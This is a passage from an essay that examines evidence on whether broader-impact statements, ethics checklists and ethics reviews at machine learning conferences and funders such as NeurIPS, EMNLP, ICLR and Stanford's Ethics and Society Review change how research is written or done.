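Two-thirds of the ethics specialists' reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and only 6% recommended removing anything. In one of these, the reviewer told a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether people were attractive. About half of the reviews asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while 27% asked for steps to reduce it. In 15% of reviews, the specialists noted that the problem was common to the whole field, and some used this to argue against rejecting the paper, much as authors had used it in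 their own defence.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. They had good reason to be agreeable, since the conference had not yet decided on their papers. The organisers verified the promised changes only where acceptance depended on them. The sample lacks the reviews of 215 rejected papers, which were not public and may have included the most serious cases.

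### Checklist answers since then

Authors with much the same thing to report choose different answers on the current checklist, so a count of the answers would separate similar responses. Dening and colleagues answered "N/A" because they saw no direct link to harm. *ModHiFi* (2025), on modifying trained models, answered "No" because the research is foundational and not tied to any application. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answered "Yes" because it includes a statement that mostly theoretical work raises no concern.

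There seems to be no large published count of answers to NeurIPS's own checklist. The closest substitute is a study of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for EMNLP and related conferences, describes the EMNLP form as "largely based on" the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two others from language processing. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted 73,922 answers from the forms of 3,214 papers accepted in 2025. They used a language model to read the forms, checked 71 of them by hand and found only three errors, so the counts are more reliable than the conclusions drawn from them.

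Their best-known figure is that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. This is a share of the 1,809 main-track papers, and it is based on a single question about whether the authors had discussed any potential risks. Authors appear to have answered "No" for only 223 papers, about 12%, so they must have answered "N/A" or left the box blank for the rest of the 53%.

Jinnath and Zhao think there should be no such answers, but the official guidance is much more lenient. ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational, encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to applications, and says an answer other than "Yes" is "perfectly acceptable" if properly justified. Many of the 53% may have been following these instructions.

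A permitted answer can still be a bad one. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist*, Li, li and colleagues (2025) answered "No" because they were only releasing data for comparing methods of spotting unusual text, which seems fairly reasonable. Cho, Jang and colleagues (2025) also answered "No" in theirs, for a tool that automatically counts errors in chest X-ray reports. If that tool missed serious errors, a hospital could trust an unsafe report-writing system. Someone would have to read the papers to learn how many of the 53% missed a real risk. The "Yes" answers need checking too, because Jinnath and Zhao found that some pointed to a limitations section containing only technical details.

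The other prominent figure, that 44.9% of justifications were poor or in bad faith, covers 2,074 explanations for "No" across the whole form, including questions about software licences and the use of AI assistants, so it is not specific to risks. Jinnath and Zhao counted an explanation as a failure if it was empty or had at most ten words. It is fair to fault the 213 empty ones, since the form requires a reason, but not the 721 brief ones without reading them. An example of a proper explanation in Jinnath and Zhao's appendix, which says that the authors used materials under their original licence, has only eight words and would count as a failure. They acknowledge that a short answer can be adequate.

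Better evidence of carelessness comes from contradictions. In 281 of the main-track forms, or 15.5%, authors answered "No" to a general question and "Yes" to one that depended on it, for example by denying that they had used or created any data or code and then saying that they had documented it. (The study's abstract puts the share of contradictory forms at 6%, without explaining the difference.)

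### Why the statements are short and favourable

Statements were probably short mainly because the 2020 rules gave authors little incentive to write more. Most authors in a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault said they had spent less than two hours on theirs. The drop in 2021, when authors could leave the discussion out, fits this explanation well. EMNLP has since tried publicity as an incentive. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review hopes that authors will think more carefully if others can see their answers, but it is hard to know whether they did because there are no earlier public forms for comparison. A wish to save effort doesn't explain the tilt towards benefits, since two sentences about a harm take no longer to write than two about a benefit.

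Authors also had little guidance in 2020, and Ashurst and colleagues found that they understood the task in very different ways. Some wrote only about effects on their technical field, some only about immediate effects, and some about whether others could reproduce their results. Others answered the template's four prompts one by one. More guidance would probably have helped, but Prunkl and colleagues warned that overly prescriptive guidance produces boilerplate, and the NIME statements support that warning.

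Prunkl and colleagues also pointed out that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down risks, so their researchers may stick to harms that don't threaten the business. Papers written entirely by company researchers opted out less often than academic ones in 2020 (7% against 11%), though the 7% is only eight papers. Employers are more likely to influence which harms authors discuss than whether they opt out.

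Barnett and colleagues found a hint of this. Of the 29 ISMIR statements that discussed ethical implications, 13 mentioned copyright infringement. They also surveyed 25 prominent papers on AI music, most written largely by industry researchers. Thirteen of these papers had an ethics statement. Only two of those statements mentioned copyright infringement, while six said the data had been obtained legally. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few statements it could be chance.

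Ashurst and colleagues also raised the possibility that some authors wrote mostly about benefits because they confused the NeurIPS statement with the impact sections of grant applications, where funders mostly want to hear about them. If so, the NSF's criterion would be partly responsible for the bias at NeurIPS, and not just an earlier example of the same problem. This is plausible, because the two requirements had nearly the same name and 65% of the accepted papers had at least one author at an American institution. But there are reasons to doubt that it explains much.

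None of the eleven types of impact that Nanayakkara and colleagues identified in NeurIPS statements is teaching or outreach. This suggests that authors did not generally carry over their habits from NSF proposals, where they would write about training students, visiting schools or widening participation in science. Nanayakkara and colleagues do quote one statement of this kind, whose authors planned to teach their tools in PhD courses.

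A simpler explanation is that researchers may have just carried on advertising the benefits of their work, as they do all the time in abstracts and introductions. Hecht and colleagues complained about this in 2018. The habit outlasted the 2020 statement. More than a third of the 2021 statements mentioned benefits, although the question was about harms. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "No" on the current checklist and explains that its introduction covers a benefit (less p-hacking, the practice of reworking an analysis until the result looks significant) but that the paper does not address any harms. Whoever filled in that form is unlikely to have mistaken it for a grant application.

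The dataset that Ashurst and colleagues published would allow a better test, because it records where each paper's authors worked. If grant applications were the cause, authors at American universities should have written benefits-only statements more often than company researchers did. Ashurst and colleagues compared statement length and opt-out rates across these groups, but reported their counts of positive and negative words only for the conference as a whole. For now, it is a reasonable guess that the NSF influenced what NeurIPS authors wrote, though that influence is probably a minor part of the explanation.

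## Whether the requirement changes research

A dull statement could still have been worth requiring if writing it led the authors to change their work. The text alone wouldn't show this, because a team that dropped a risky experiment has no reason to mention it. Better evidence comes from asking authors whether they changed anything and from following papers and projects over time.

### How a statement could help or do harm

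Prunkl and colleagues described four ways the NeurIPS statement might do some good. The first, which they called anticipation, is that the people who built a method know its limits and may see its uses and dangers before anyone else, which would give slow-moving regulators more time. The second is action, when the authors change direction, other researchers work on a fix, or a government passes a rule. Third, authors might get used to reflecting on consequences and choose different projects years later. The fourth is coordination, since anyone who read many of the statements could see which risks the field agreed on and which it disputed.

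Writing a statement can make an author reflect even if nobody reads it, but the other benefits mostly depend on someone using what the author wrote. Suppose a team writes that its face-recognition method often fails on blurred footage. This is useful if a police force reads it before buying the system, or if the team fixes the fault. Otherwise the team has foreseen a harm without preventing it. There seems to be no published case of a policymaker acting on a NeurIPS statement, and the best-documented readers are researchers who studied the statements.

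Prunkl and colleagues also thought the requirement could backfire. It might trivialise ethics by suggesting that a computer scientist can settle in a paragraph what specialists study for years. Researchers who resented writing the statement might come to resent responsible research in general. A statement that omitted or understated a risk might falsely reassure readers. A separate section could also lead researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete at the end. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, removed a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

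Asking authors to describe benefits may also help them justify dubious work. The work-in-progress paper *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (2026) uses "sidepromising" to mean developing a harmful technology while connecting it to hypothetical future benefits. Authors can also do this in an introduction, so the statement wouldn't cause the practice, but it could make the practice look like ethical reflection.

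### What authors reported in 2020

The main evidence on how authors experienced the 2020 requirement is a small survey in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020). The survey received 50 responses through social media, email lists and Slack channels, and only 37 of the respondents (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether the respondents were representative of NeurIPS authors, and people with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to answer.

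A large majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement. About 84% wrote it with only their co-authors, while the other 16%, apparently six people, took other approaches such as getting outside help. More than three-quarters believed that the statement played no part in the decision on their paper, so spending less than two hours on it seems reasonable.

The survey found signs of both reflection and resentment. One respondent thought the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research", and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey had few respondents and no control over who they were, so it can't show which reaction was more common among NeurIPS authors.

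Abuhamad and Rheault asked about writing the statement, its effect on the paper's chances of acceptance and people's views of the requirement, but reported nothing about whether authors had changed their research. A survey in 2020 could hardly have found much change, since NeurIPS announced the rule early that year, when many authors must have been well into their projects. Any effect on the choice of research would have appeared in later work. A follow-up with the same people two years later would have been more informative, though by then NeurIPS had dropped the separate statement.

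### What ethics review changed

The clearest consequences in 2020 came from ethics review. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog, reproduces the program chairs' account. The chairs recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who received 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had been flagged for ethical concerns. The chairs rejected four of these papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some authors had to revise the broader-impact section thoroughly, and others had to change the work itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

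These decisions affected what NeurIPS published, but they don't show that writing a statement affected what anyone chose to study. Reviewers flagged the research, and the rules did not allow the chairs to reject a paper for its statement alone, so NeurIPS could have rejected the same four papers without requiring statements. The four teams had also finished their work and could submit it elsewhere. Removing a dataset is a real change, but it came after the authors had designed the project and run the experiments.

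Ethics review could still deter people from starting projects they expect a conference to reject. This effect is hard to observe, but four rejections among more than 9,000 submissions are a weak deterrent. Computational Complexity also pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria the chairs had used, so researchers would have had little guidance on how to avoid rejection.

Rejections were even rarer in 2021, when reviewers flagged 265 papers. Bengio and colleagues report that the chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, all of which eventually got in, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

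The best evidence on what happens after reviewers flag a paper on ethical grounds comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference similar to NeurIPS that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, of which 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. They found later public versions of 446 of the withdrawn or rejected papers, compared each with the original, and judged whether the authors had dealt with the reviewer's concern.

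| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

Most of the authors (83%) did not change the methods and procedures that had worried the reviewer. The other 17% made changes such as removing identifying information, seeking approval from a review board or adding safety tests.

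Some of the 83% may have had nothing to fix, because some flags deserve no response. At NeurIPS in 2021, when two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about a third of cases. ICLR's flags may be no more reliable. Nishi and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have missed any project that researchers abandoned because of a flag, which would be the largest effect. On the other hand, some of the 17% may have made their changes for unrelated reasons, since comparing two versions of a paper doesn't show why it changed.

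Nishi and colleagues looked for motives by reading the full review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author compared peer review to a "coin flip".

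A reviewer's flag concerns a specific paper and carries some risk of rejection, yet it seldom changes the paper's method. A general request for a paragraph on society, with almost no penalty attached, probably changes even less in any one project. But it reaches every author, so it could matter overall even if it changed only one project in a hundred. Only 2% of the 2021 statements that Liu and colleagues read described a step the authors had taken to reduce a harm, and the requirement may not have prompted those steps.

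### Asking before the work begins

Asking earlier did not help on its own in a British trial of risk registers, reported by Owen and Goldberg in 2010, where no applicant addressed future effects on society. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had called for nanoscience that could capture carbon dioxide and put it to use. EAUC (2010), in a summary of a workshop on the trial, describes the call as combining two emerging fields whose wider impacts were already known to be highly uncertain. If applicants missed the social questions in that call, a mathematician with a new optimisation method is unlikely to do better using the same form.

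A later British case ended more dramatically, with the withdrawal of a field trial. Owen and a colleague, Macnaghten, developed a framework for responsible innovation, which was applied to the country's first trial of a technology meant to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. According to the REF case study *Governing science and technology responsibly*, applying the framework led to the withdrawal. British universities write these case studies to get credit for the influence of their research, so this claim deserves some caution. The project was also unusually controversial, and close scrutiny of one experiment is very different from a form that every applicant fills in.

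Stanford University has tried something closer to a general requirement. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review, which covers projects seeking money from a large AI funding program there. Applicants submit a statement describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design will reduce them. The program selects the proposals it wants to fund on their merits, then sends them to the review. At least two academics read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and another from a different field, such as philosophy or sociology. They can ask for a written response or a meeting, and the program releases the money only after the review is complete.

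In the early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing each risk. The panel asked one team building AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing the system to be used with a teacher in the room.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six large and 35 small. It asked for a response on all six large ones and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panelists raised a problem that the researchers had not mentioned. This is fairly strong evidence that researchers working alone miss problems, even when funding depends on their answer, though panelists whose job is to look for problems will usually find some.

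Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that 58% of surveyed researchers on the small projects felt that the process had influenced the design of their research. The 95% confidence interval is 37% to 77%, so the true figure could be well under half. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new research question to an extra sentence in the proposal.

The interviews are more informative. Of 16 researchers, four named a concrete change to their project. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another had changed the project's approach to privacy and misuse. Bernstein and colleagues count a third as having changed the main research question, but the researcher said only that "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on the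 design. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data, so even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

All of this evidence is self-reported by people who had just received a grant. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no other way to tell what the researchers would have done without the review. About a third of the projects surveyed did not respond, and a few participants said they had applied partly because of the review. This is still the best evidence that a requirement of this kind can change research. The review differs from the NeurIPS statement in its timing, use of outside experts, back-and-forth with researchers and control over funding, and Bernstein and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences.

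Later figures describe a much larger program but don't show whether the requirement changes research. In its response to an NSF request for information, Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and involved more than 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80% of the AI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These percentages cover the risks people discussed, and the response includes no count of projects that changed or of teams that kept the promises they made to get funding.

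It does describe one project whose researchers did more than promise to act. They were developing a way to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and an example in the statement template helped them realise that someone could use their method to find poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for more help. The panel then began work on a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a good example of reflection leading to action, though it was presumably chosen because it went well.

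### Help with the writing

Better tools could help authors who want to write a useful answer but don't know how. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% said that examples of good statements would have helped them. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan developed an impact-assessment template for company researchers and tried it with 15 research interns (*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, 2025). A trial like this can show which questions people find helpful, but not much about whether a company changes its research, since interns seldom decide what a laboratory works on.

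In 2024, NeurIPS tried offering authors advice from a language model before they submitted. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues built the assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 and describe it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). It compared authors' checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements. Using it was voluntary, and reviewers never saw its output. About 70% of the 63 authors in the main survey analysis found it useful.

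The results on societal impact are very limited. In 40 cases, authors ran the same paper through the assistant twice, and in three of these they changed their answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "Yes". They may have added a discussion of impacts, or just noticed that they already had one. Most authors lengthened their explanations, and when Goldberg and colleagues asked authors what else they would change, the most common answer was more detail in the checklist itself. Changing the research because of its effects on society was not among the main themes in the answers.

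Goldberg and colleagues also found that an author could get better marks from the assistant by having AI rewrite the explanations with invented justifications. Today's models would probably give more accurate advice than GPT-4 did, but they make it easier to produce a plausible paragraph about societal impact without thinking about it.

### Strengthen it, move it or drop it

Some researchers want conferences to be stricter. Computer security conferences already reserve the right to reject work on ethical grounds, and the interviewees in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) commonly saw this as essential. Most thought a conference should reject even very important results if researchers obtained them unethically. This is a sensible rule for misconduct such as collecting personal data without consent, because reviewers can find out what happened, but it is much harder to apply to guesses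 about how others will use a method in ten years.

Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then check the concern without telling the paper's other reviewers. This would address the concessions that disappear after a rejection. A mistaken flag would also follow a paper to its next conference, although authors could explain why they disagreed with it.

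They also propose an ethics submission before the full paper, which could cover data collection and experimental design. Barnett and colleagues suggest a smaller step, requiring the statement with the abstract, a week before the paper is due. That might prevent a rushed paragraph on the last night, but a week isn't enough time to redesign a project. An earlier submission would leave time for that, but it would require many more reviewers, some of whom would read about projects that never became papers. NeurIPS had already gone from 22 ethics reviewers in 2020 to 105 in 2021, and it invited 328 people to serve in 2022.

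In 2024, Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section and cite scholars who have studied the technology's social effects, instead of writing from their own impressions. Hullman argued that machine learning researchers know how to find and cite relevant work, but few have training in ethics. Authors might also write this section earlier than they would write a statement at the end of the paper, though Hullman doubted that this would often change the research.

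A commenter on the post thought the plan would make things worse. Authors would hunt for any critical paper to cite just before the deadline, and a few early critiques would collect thousands of citations regardless of quality. By comparison, an empty paragraph only wastes time. The problem seems serious if every paper must cite a critique, but less so if researchers doing theoretical work can still opt out, as Hullman assumed they could.

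Others would rather give funders the main responsibility. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* recommends a specific trustworthiness assessment for every call for AI research and development. Stanford HAI asked the NSF to add possible harms to its Broader Impacts section and to recruit reviewers who understand both the research and its social setting. Such reviewers would bring the outside knowledge that the British applicants lacked, and would partly answer the old complaint that NSF reviewers aren't qualified to judge effects on society.

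Funders can't impose requirements on companies that pay for their own research. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting other resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns. Each company would have to choose to do this, whereas a conference can impose a requirement on every author who wants to publish there.

US federal rules limit the use of institutional review boards as an alternative, because they direct the boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) agreed with another group of scholars that researchers should prevent harm to communities, but disagreed with that group's plan for large changes to the boards. Waeiss and Levi's preference for a separate process is unsurprising, since they help to run the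 Stanford review.

The case for dropping the requirement is that nobody has shown it works. The same commenter on Hullman's post asked for evidence that impact statements had done anything but "pad papers with boilerplate", and argued that the default assumption should be that they have no effect. Hullman said only that there should be a better way to do it if conferences were going to require the statements, and didn't defend them.

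Writing the statements takes time, but not an enormous amount. If each took an hour, the statements for the 9,000 or so NeurIPS submissions of 2020 would have required about four and a half years of one person's full-time work. That could be worthwhile if the requirement improved even a handful of projects. If it improved none, the time would be wasted, and the resentment in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey would be a further harm.

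The commenter suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and checking a year later whether their impacts seemed any less ethical. This trial would be easy to start, but measuring the result would be very hard, since most papers have no visible effect on society within a year. Exempting papers at submission would also be too late to affect the research in them. In a better trial, the organizers would tell randomly chosen research groups before they began a project that they would have to write a statement, and then compare their choices of data, methods and topics with those of groups that didn't have to.
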